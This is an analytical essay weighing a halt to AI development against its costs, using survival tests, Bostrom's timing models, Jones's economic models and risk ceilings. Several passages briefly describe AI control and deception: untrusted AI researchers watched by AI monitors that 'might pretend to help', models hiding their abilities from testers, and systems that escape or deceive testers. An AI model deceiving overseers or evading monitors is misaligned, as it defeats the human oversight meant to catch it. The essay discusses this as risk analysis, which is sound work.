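Alexander expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, but he still puts the risk 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. He doesn't say where present efforts fall in that range. If they are in the middle, a halt that turned every team into a really good one would lower his 20% estimate of the risk to about 10%. That reduction is enough to justify a five-year halt but not a 30-year one.

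In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates a much bigger effect. He compares five situations that differ in how much governments and companies care about safety. In the best one, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled approach to powerful AI, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. In the worst, hardly anyone makes an effort, and he puts it at 75%. Ten years at Alexander's background rate carry a 5% risk, so the chance of survival is about 88% in the best situation and 25% in the worst.

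Greenblatt's best situation has more political will, more money and more cautious companies as well as more years, so a ten-year halt alone would not reduce the risk from 75% to 7%. His figures are also one researcher's judgement, so they aren't independent evidence that time helps.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world won't have that time on its present course, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The proposal, called Plan A, is mainly a slowdown, with a pause in the middle.

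Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the extra years would be used for alignment research. The United States and China would let AI advance, under joint monitoring, until it matched the top human experts, and would then hold it there. These AIs would do the research in guarded data centres, with other AIs watching them. There could be billions of these researchers, so they might do tens of billions of researcher-years of work in a few calendar years. If this worked, P1 could fall very quickly. The plan depends on getting useful research out of AIs that nobody fully trusts and that might pretend to help. The guards and monitors that contain these AIs would not contain a superintelligence.

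On this plan, stopping today would be a mistake, since today's AIs can't do the research. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer raises a related objection to the AI Futures Project's second choice, an almost complete pause of unspecified length. The reviewer thinks such a pause would slow some of the more promising safety research and increase the danger from secret projects.

In *AI pause*, Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts survey, answers the objection to Gloor that people should save the pause for later. She writes that people who want to wait imagine a fixed amount of "pausing credit" that they should spend when the most advanced AI is available to help. She doubts that anyone can stop at exactly the right second, because stopping takes time, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and by the time everyone is confident of the danger it will be very late to begin.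 She also thinks that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. One commenter worried that an early pause with little visible benefit could discredit the idea, and was about evenly split on whether such a pause would make a later one more or less likely.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the world can halt AI development for five years in total. During the halt, each year of safety work lowers a 20% risk of catastrophe by one percentage point with today's AI, or by three points with AI that matches the top experts. Halting now would lower the risk by five points, and halting later would lower it by 15. Halting later is therefore better if it has more than a one-in-three chance of happening in time. Below that, it lowers the risk by less than five points on average, and halting now is better. The comparison would be the same for a 95% risk if the reductions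 were the same.

Supporters of a halt don't have to be sure that it would work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *We're not ready* that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He also thought that "even decades might or might not be enough time to prepare". He explained that improving information security takes years and that nobody can predict when the breakthroughs that alignment needs will come.

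The test can account for Karnofsky's doubts because P1 is an average over the ways the research might turn out. Suppose five years of work has an even chance of cutting a 20% risk to 2% or achieving nothing. P1 is then 11%, well below the 17.9% limit for a five-year halt. If the same even chance took 30 years of work, 11% would be too high.

The world has never halted AI development and resumed it, so any evidence that time lowers the risk has to be indirect. Researchers can build AIs with deliberate flaws, such as a hidden goal, and give them to colleagues who don't know what the flaw is. If the colleagues catch more of the flaws in the same set of models each year, then time spent on a fixed generation of AI is helping. If their success rate stays flat for several years, a halt would probably only delay the risk. This evidence would be weaker than it looks, because a method that finds a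 planted goal in today's AI may miss one that a superintelligence is trying to hide.

Some protective work is easier to predict. Alexander reports that the technology for the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres needs another one or two years. That work would very likely be finished during a short halt, which would lower the risk by however much monitoring helps. The case for a halt of several decades must depend on alignment breakthroughs whose timing Karnofsky couldn't predict.

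Forecasters could also estimate P1 directly, for halts of one, five, ten and 30 years. The answers would still be opinions, but they would show whether people expect the benefit to come early or late in a halt. They would also show which opponents of a halt think the risk is small and which think a halt wouldn't reduce it.

The risk with a halt also depends on the rules for resuming development. A halt with an end date has a fixed background risk but an uncertain P1, because the date arrives whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions instead of a date. If scientists apply its safety condition honestly, P1 will be low, but the background risk is uncertain because nobody knows how long the halt will last.

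Suppose the condition guarantees a P1 of 1%. At Alexander's background rate, a person who puts P0 at 20% should accept a halt of up to about 41 years to reach that level, and a person who puts P0 at 95% should accept more than five centuries. Alexander, who puts P0 at 20%, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the balance between AI and the other dangers allows for a delay of "decades and not centuries". The calculation leaves out any harm from the waiting itself, although many people alive today would die before a halt of several decades ended.

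## Counting the cost of delay, and for whom

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. A superintelligence that went well might cure nearly everything that kills them, so a halt could lead to more deaths even if it makes AI safer. At the present rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year halt and nearly 1.9 billion during a 30-year one. The survival test doesn't count these deaths, because it measures only whether civilisation survives.

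How much the losses from delay weigh against a halt depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, while on the impersonal view the lives of possible future people count too. Nick Bostrom has worked out the losses on each view, in papers 23 years apart, and reached almost opposite answers.

### If future people count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by calculating how many possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies we live in, has about 10¹³ stars, and he supposes that advanced technology could support ten billion people around each. In every century that those stars go unsettled, 10²³ possible lives are therefore lost, or more than ten trillion a second. If those lives would be worth living, nothing seems to matter more than speed.

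He concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity never has that future also loses 1% of it, on average. So a one-point cut in existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

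By the same arithmetic, the time lost in a five-year halt matters about as much as a rise in risk of half a millionth of a percentage point. On the impersonal view, the delay therefore matters very little, and the case for a halt depends almost entirely on the survival test. This holds whether the starting estimate is 20% or 95%.

That doesn't mean waiting for perfect safety. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a timing model to reach the same stopping rule as the survival test. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

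Bostrom's 2003 argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up the good in people's lives, however many people there are, and doesn't give later good much less weight. But it also needs the premise that bringing happy people into existence is good, which many people reject.

### If only people alive now count

One reason to reject that premise is that nearly everything we do changes who gets born. If governments halt AI, different couples will meet and have different children, so hardly any particular future person is better or worse off because of the halt. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

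Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that, if we count only people alive today, the stakes depend on whether any of them could survive until advanced technology stops ageing. If so, those people would have far more to lose, both from a catastrophe and from a delay, and we would have to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Otherwise, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, a loss he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease.

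In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He also supposes that, if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, a person can expect to live about 1,400 more years (1 / 0.0007).

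Suppose a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. People then have an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years ahead of them if they launch, and 40 if they never do. Launching gives them more years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400

which is about 97%. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a launch is worth 1,120 years of life per person. For someone at 95%, it is worth 70, which is still more than 40.

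The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 95% would then no longer launch, though someone who put it at 20% still would. Bostrom also calculates that if people gained 20 years and life became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

His x covers only deaths, so an AI that took permanent control and left people alive would not count. Because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of one might be even higher than 97%. But the figure could also need to be lower, because some people could end up in permanent servitude, and his scale has no outcome worse than death.

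For deciding on a halt, the bigger limitation is that the 97% comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Few people who want a halt want it to last forever. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose treaty would have no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually. Someone can put the risk well below 97%, agree that launching now is better than never launching, and still think that launching in ten years is better than either.

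### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom's timing model covers that case. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before launch and one in 1,400 each year after a successful launch, and that safety work steadily reduces the risk of launching.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the launch is delayed by a year. One person in 40 dies during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life, or 1,120 years in expectation. That averages 28 years for everyone alive. People also gain one year of life before facing the danger, so the net loss is 27 years each. Each percentage point that safety work takes off the risk adds 14 years per person (1% of 1,400). The delay is therefore worthwhile if the risk falls by more than 27/14, or about 1.9 percentage points, during the year.

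At 95%, the people who die lose only a 5% chance of 1,400 years. The average loss is 1.75 years, the extra year of life makes up for one of them, and 0.75 / 14 is about 0.05 points. In general, waiting pays while the yearly cut in risk is greater than

m0 × (1 − P) − m1

where P is the current risk, m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom doesn't put the rule in this form, but it follows from his equations. If safety work removes a constant proportion r of the remaining risk, the yearly cut is r × P, and setting the two sides equal gives the risk at which to launch, (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). The formula in his appendix gives the time it takes to reach that level. Above a risk of 97%, the right-hand side of the rule is negative, so waiting pays even if nobody learns anything, which is his original threshold again.

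So even someone who counts only living people can favour a delay at a moderate estimate of the risk. At 20%, she should wait as long as she expects each year of delay to cut the risk by at least two points, about five times the 0.4 points a year that the survival test requires. In the earlier example, safety work cuts a 20% risk by one point a year with today's AI and by three points a year with AI that matches the top experts. Halting at either stage is worthwhile on the impersonal view, but only the later halt is worthwhile in Bostrom's model.

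The table gives his optimal waits for the two estimates, at three speeds of safety work.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at the start | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | 95% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch now |
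| 10% | 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 95% | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 4.2 years |

(For the 31 years, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3, the same as for a risk of 80%. That appears to be a slip, since Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

The best wait is short when safety work is fast, because the work is soon done. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, it is also short when safety work is slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. Long waits are best when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

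Discounting means giving less weight to years of life the further off they are. It usually makes people less patient, but here it makes the waits longer. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 of today's years, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch therefore less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35, while the danger of dying at launch is just as immediate. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%, so somebody who discounts at 3% and puts the risk at 95% would choose never to launch.

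Making life after launch better has the opposite effect, because each year of delay postpones the better life. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, the threshold goes back up to about 72%. The best choice also changes from waiting 2.6 years to launching at once for a person who faces a 20% risk and expects safety work to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. But at that speed of safety work, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below about 34%.

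In the same set-up, a five-year halt is worthwhile only if it brings a 20% risk below 9.7%, whereas the survival test required 17.9%. A 30-year halt can't be worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk below about 51%, even if it makes AI perfectly safe, because more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, it is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 92.6%.

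### How many people die in the next few years

Bostrom's results overstate the harm of short halts because they use a simplified death rate of one person in 40, or 2.5% of the population, each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of roughly eight billion people. He gets the average remaining lifespan about right but assumes too many early deaths. Much of the world's population is young, and most of their deaths are decades away.

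With a death rate of 0.8% and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's wait has to cut the risk by a little under 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, not 1.9. A five-year halt has to bring the risk below about 17%, close to the limit set by the survival test. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the person in the table who waits eight months would wait nearly 11 years, though the rate would rise somewhat as the people now alive grow older. If the risk is 95%, a year's wait is worthwhile even if safety work achieves nothing, because the year of life that everyone gains is worth more than the slim chances lost by the people who die during it.

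On these figures the two views nearly agree about short halts. They still disagree about long halts and about short ones that achieve little, such as Lukas Gloor's example of a five-year pause that cuts extinction risk from 5% to 4%. That reduction would save about 80 million lives on average, but nearly 300 million people would lose their chance of a cure, so the pause is worthwhile only if we give some weight to future people.

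### Who gains from speed

Individuals differ widely from these averages. If launching now carries a 20% risk, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year benefits from waiting that year only if it cuts the risk by about eight percentage points. For a healthy adult with a one-in-a-thousand chance, a cut of less than a tenth of a point is enough. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a good one. The old, the sick and the poor should therefore generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

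Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. That principle gives extra weight to the interests of the old and the sick, which makes the best date earlier than in the table. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom's result depends on what makes someone badly off. If a life is complete at about 70, and further years add little, then the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this idea, arguing that people may think 70 years are enough because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He adds that the very old value their time even now, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month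 of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Fast now and slow later

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the speed of safety work changes over time. Until someone builds an AI that can replace human experts, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects progress to speed up sharply and then slow.

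In one of his eight scenarios, the AI is five years away, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. Safety work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year, before slowing. Someone who starts with a 20% estimate of the risk should pause for less than four months before putting the system to wide use, and someone who starts at 95% should pause for four and a half years. If they could also choose how fast to develop the AI, the person at 20% would skip the five years entirely and then pause for 16 months, while the person at 95% would not speed up at all.

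Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For moderates, this is an argument against halting now and for a short halt later. But in his model all the danger comes at launch, so a finished system that researchers are still testing in the lab can't harm anyone. If the system might escape or deceive its testers, part of the risk arrives as soon as it exists, and a pause that starts then comes too late to remove that part.

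Bostrom is cautious about what the models prove. In the note that opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he had meant to analyse the impersonal view too, but that this work "might never get done". The paper concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date, and a badly run pause could itself do harm.

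### The case against the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's disclaimers unsatisfactory. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should carry great weight in what we do now, and Häggström is dismayed to see him leave future people out. He thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom deny responsibility for reckless advice while policymakers act on it. He believes scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first and what they put off.

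Bostrom told readers who made similar complaints that he doesn't base his whole ethics on the person-affecting view. He thinks it might deserve some weight, like one party in a parliament of moral theories, and that it is useful to find out how that party would vote. He pointed out that he had spent years on the impersonal view, and that governments come much closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. When one critic replied that states plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, Bostrom answered that they spend far more on the living and leave their debts to later generations.

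That is a fair defence of the paper as a study of one view, but it doesn't make 97%, or any date in the table, a recommendation for someone who also cares even a little about the future.

A comparison that circulated among the paper's readers shows why. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can stand for the fraction of people who die. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then as good as the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors get 1,400 years of life in both cases. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to accept the certain deaths. But anyone who cares at all about what comes after should prefer them to the gamble, because the remaining 3% could rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave no survivors. So anyone who refuses the certain deaths should also refuse the gamble.

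Bostrom replied that the 97% was not meant as an acceptable risk, only as the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that his later models add other considerations. He also suggested that killing people is different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the second deal leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they appeal to values outside the model, so they are reasons to doubt that counting years of life can settle whether to launch, at 97% or at lower figures. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in his basic model is when the risk is still 32%.

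Häggström's other complaint is that the model counts people's wellbeing but leaves out most of what they want. Many people want their children to grow up and humanity to go on after them. Bostrom does discuss concern for family, but he thinks these preferences roughly cancel, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while her grandson might prefer an earlier one for hers. That covers only relatives who are already alive, and leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which Häggström says he has.

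Even slight concern for later generations changes the best launch date a great deal. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 20% and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, living people do best by waiting eight months. They then launch at a risk of about 19% and have a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a twentieth of those years for later generations, they could wait more than seven years and launch at a risk of about 9%. They can halve the risk for so small a loss because a launch somewhat after the best date is nearly as good for them.

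### Now or never

Another weakness is that the 97% figure depends on the assumption that nobody alive will live much past a normal lifespan without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine might give people the same 1,400 years in time, the case for launching now is weaker. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, never launching is better than launching now if medicine has just over a 2% chance of doing this. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, that chance would have to be about 79%.

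Bostrom does consider better medicine, and writes that it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. In another set of calculations, he assumes that death rates before launch fall to one in 1,400. In the scenario with the longest waits, this lengthens the best pause from about six years to 25 for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 95%, but leaves it at 16 months for someone who puts it at 20%.

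He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he builds elaborate models of how fast safety work might go. When a reader raised this, he agreed that progress against ageing would justify a later launch. He said such progress had been slow so far but that weaker AI might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late instead of early. An estimate would help more than any of his extra scenarios, at least for people who put the risk from AI high, because even a few percent chance of a breakthrough could change their choice.

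Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from an online supplement to their book. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds, but they want it to take the time to do the job properly. They argue that rushing would not save the people who would die during a delay, because a rushed superintelligence would kill them too. They think sick people have better chances with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI. For those who die in the meantime, they suggest brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

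Their point about the same people dying holds only if the risk of catastrophe is about as high as they estimate. At a 20% risk, a launch would save most of the people whom a delay would let die, so the loss from delay is real. Brain preservation, if it works, would reduce that loss at any level of risk. Bostrom said there was a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up. In his basic model, at a 20% risk, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. If half of those who died during the halt could be revived later, the required cut would fall to about 0.9 points.

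Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families to run this risk on their behalf, or asked the families whether they want to run it.

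## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Two people can agree that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and on how good success would be, but disagree about whether to launch because they differ in risk tolerance. One weighs the good outcome against the bad and thinks the gamble is worth taking. The other thinks that no benefit justifies so large a chance of killing everyone, or that nobody has the right to take that chance without asking the people who would die.

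Economists usually handle such choices with expected utility. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Two people who do this with the same probabilities and values will make the same choice. But people can agree on the facts of a good outcome, such as how rich everyone would be, and still disagree about how much those riches are worth.

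### What extra wealth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around that difference in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The working paper that came before it, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the calculations in full. He sets the value of being dead at zero and the value of a year of life at

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, which keeps growing however rich people get. Above 1, the value of a year has an upper limit, ū.

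Jones chooses ū so that a year of an average American's life is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 compared with $40,000. With γ = 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life today scores 6, and a year with unlimited wealth scores 7.

In his simplest version, an AI makes everyone 10% richer each year that it runs, with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Running it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). With γ = 1, people reach that point when they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the risk is 2%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that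 at all three values of γ, so nobody should switch the AI on.

The acceptable risk also depends on income. With γ = 2 and the 1% yearly danger, if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, Jones's formula implies that someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run the AI for more than 11 years, accepting a total risk of about 11%. Someone with twice the average would never switch it on. They have the same beliefs and the same γ, and disagree only because the richer person has more to lose and less to gain.

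In the fuller version, Jones compares using the AI permanently with never using it. Jones assumes that all the danger comes at the start and that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
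| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If unlimited wealth raises the score from 6 to 7, and the score would otherwise stay at 6, the gamble breaks even at a risk of one in seven, about 14%. But ordinary growth would also raise the score, and at the rate Jones discounts the future, this halves the gain from the gamble and lowers the break-even risk to 7.1%.

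Longer lives change the result because they are measured in the same units as extinction. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and deaths add another 1%. If AI halves the death rate, the combined rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, even for people who hardly care about extra wealth. If the planner gives nearly full weight to the future, halving the death rate justifies a risk of over 90%, for much the same reason that Bostrom's model reached 97%.

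Jones doubts the top row because, at γ = 1 or below, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. Economists also mostly use values above 1. So someone who puts the risk at 20% should prefer never building the AI to launching it now, unless they expect it to lengthen lives a great deal. At a 95% risk, launching now is the better choice only in the last column of the top row, and only by a small margin.

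Like Bostrom's 97%, these cutoffs compare launching now with never launching. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can, and then apply his cutoffs. He also warns that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the cutoffs should be lower.

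### Models with a pause or a different planner

Tom Houlden added a pause to the simplest version of Jones's model. He assumed that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and that a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause did slightly more harm than good. It helped only when extra wealth kept much of its value as people got richer and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. He also calculated the best length for a pause, but later found an error in the code. With the error corrected, pausing is the best choice in more cases.

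A pause would help least when people care least about getting richer, because they would run the AI only briefly and so never face much danger. Houlden and Jones both assume that somebody can switch the AI off once it has made people rich enough. If a misaligned superintelligence would prevent that, running the AI briefly would not keep the danger small, and the case for a pause is stronger than these results suggest.

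Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a much lower tolerance for risk than Jones does. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and growth of 30% a year under an AI that has taken over, which may turn out to be misaligned and kill everyone at once. With their preferred value of 1.5 for θ (Jones's γ) and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) With θ = 1, the limit rises to 45%.

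The 0.28% limit depends heavily on an assumption about how rich people are now. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Setting today's consumption at 47,000 times that minimum reproduces their results almost exactly. That figure looks like a yearly income in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar. People that far above the minimum gain almost nothing from more wealth, so a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formulas would give a limit of about 6%, and Jones's would give about 10% for the same curvature.

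The planner also gives little weight to the distant future. At a 3% discount rate, everything more than 196 years away has only 0.28% of the total weight, so she would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction at that point. Anyone who counts future generations equally would reject it.

Their willingness-to-pay results are more useful for judging a halt. Even with θ = 1, where the planner would take a 45% risk to get the AI rather than never have it, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. Their formulas, applied to a delay, imply that she should also accept a halt of about eight years if it removed that 10% risk completely.

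### Giving more weight to the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can reasonably care about risk itself, and not only about how much each outcome is worth. Suppose you can have £10 for certain, or flip a coin for £25 or nothing. The sums are small enough that each pound is worth about the same to you. The flip pays £12.50 on average, so an expected-utility maximiser would take it.

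Buchak's risk-weighted theory starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person might use the square of the probability. The coin flip is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 25, or £6.25, to her, so she keeps the £10. She values money exactly as the other person does and agrees that the coin is fair.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose catastrophe has a value of 0, life without superintelligence a value of 1, and success a value of 1.5. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, someone who averages the outcomes values launching at 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and therefore launches. The cautious person, who squares the 0.8, values launching at 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96 and so prefers never to launch.

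This caution doesn't always affect whether a temporary halt is worthwhile. If launching now and launching later would each end in either catastrophe or the same success, everyone should choose the option with the better chance of success, however cautious they are. They can disagree once delay makes success less valuable. Suppose a halt raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%. The person who goes by the average outcome should accept it if a later success keeps at least 94% of its value, and the cautious person should accept it if a later success keeps at least 89%, so she would give up about twice as much of the benefits for the same five-point gain.

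Defenders of expected utility object that people who weigh risks in Buchak's way can want to abandon a plan halfway through without having learned anything surprising. She accepts that such people may need to commit to their plans in advance. Governments would find it difficult to keep such a commitment during a halt.

### Fixed ceilings

Engineers and regulators often set a limit on risk without weighing it against the benefits each time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A reactor that just met this benchmark for 40 years would have about a 0.4% chance of such an accident, which need not kill anyone. American and European aviation regulators expect any single kind of failure that would bring down an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A 10% chance of human extinction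 is far outside both limits.

Those limits work because engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long records. AI companies have mostly set limits on what a model can do instead. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated a model's abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action from "low" to "critical". The worst of the four ratings determined whether the company could release the model. Nobody can convert such a limit into a probability of catastrophe. Häggström adds that no finite amount of testing covers everything a model may meet after release, and that a clever model might hide its abilities from the testers.

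According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because other things threaten humanity too and AI might save us from them. By Alexander's figures for the background risk, the world has a 2% chance of destroying itself every four years even without AI. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a forum discussion of Jones's model, one participant reads Jones's cutoffs as calculations of the ideal Faust parameter. A commenter objects that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so accepts far too much risk.

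Häggström declines to say how much risk is acceptable, but he thinks the limit should be far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. He also considers a limit of one in a million. A product with that chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, but he hesitates to rely on this calculation because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions, such as that nobody should cross a street in case it starts a world war.

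A 1% ceiling on the total chance of catastrophe would rule out launching now at a 20% risk. But on Alexander's figures, it would also rule out a five-year halt, which carries about a 2.5% risk that something else destroys civilisation. Even a two-year halt would slightly exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling forbids every option, it doesn't help anyone choose.

The obvious fix is to count only the risk from AI, which would allow a halt of any length. But this can lead to terrible decisions. Suppose the AI risk is already down to 2%, and getting it below 1% would take another 30 years. The world would face a 14% risk from other causes to remove one percentage point of AI risk. Another fix is to choose whichever option comes closest to the ceiling, but that means choosing the lowest total risk, as the survival test already does.

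Another idea is to limit the delay as well as the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models both limits when nobody knows in advance how productive safety research will be. In the model, safety research shares computing power with the work that makes AI more capable. If safety research goes slowly, the deadline can arrive while the risk is still above the ceiling, and governments then have to decide which limit to break.

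A ceiling on risk makes more sense as a rule for AI developers than for society as a whole. A regulator can refuse a company a licence, as it would for a reactor, until the company shows that its risk is below 1%, and leave governments to decide how long the whole field should wait. Under that rule, the regulator would refuse the licence whether the estimated risk was 20% or 95%.

### Taking the risk again and again

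A risk that looks acceptable once can become unacceptable if people keep taking it. Taking a 5% risk of catastrophe fourteen times gives a 51% chance of at least one catastrophe, since 0.95^14 is about 0.49. Häggström applies this to Aaronson's 2%. If that were an acceptable risk for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one, and for every rival company's models. After a few dozen releases, human extinction would be more likely than not.

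*On extinction risk over time and AI* goes further, arguing that people who accept one risk of extinction because the reasons seem good will accept the next one too, so the only safe time to draw the line is now. Postponing it to a later date doesn't help, because people can always postpone it again. The paper compares repeatedly accepting such risks to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round.

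The conclusion is too strong. Accepting one risk doesn't commit someone to accepting every later one. They could, for example, set a limit on the total. The essay itself makes exceptions for an AI that would lower the overall risk of extinction, and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction. But the essay is right that a limit for each release gives little protection. Ten releases with a 2% risk each carry a combined risk of about 18%, close to the moderate estimate of 20%.

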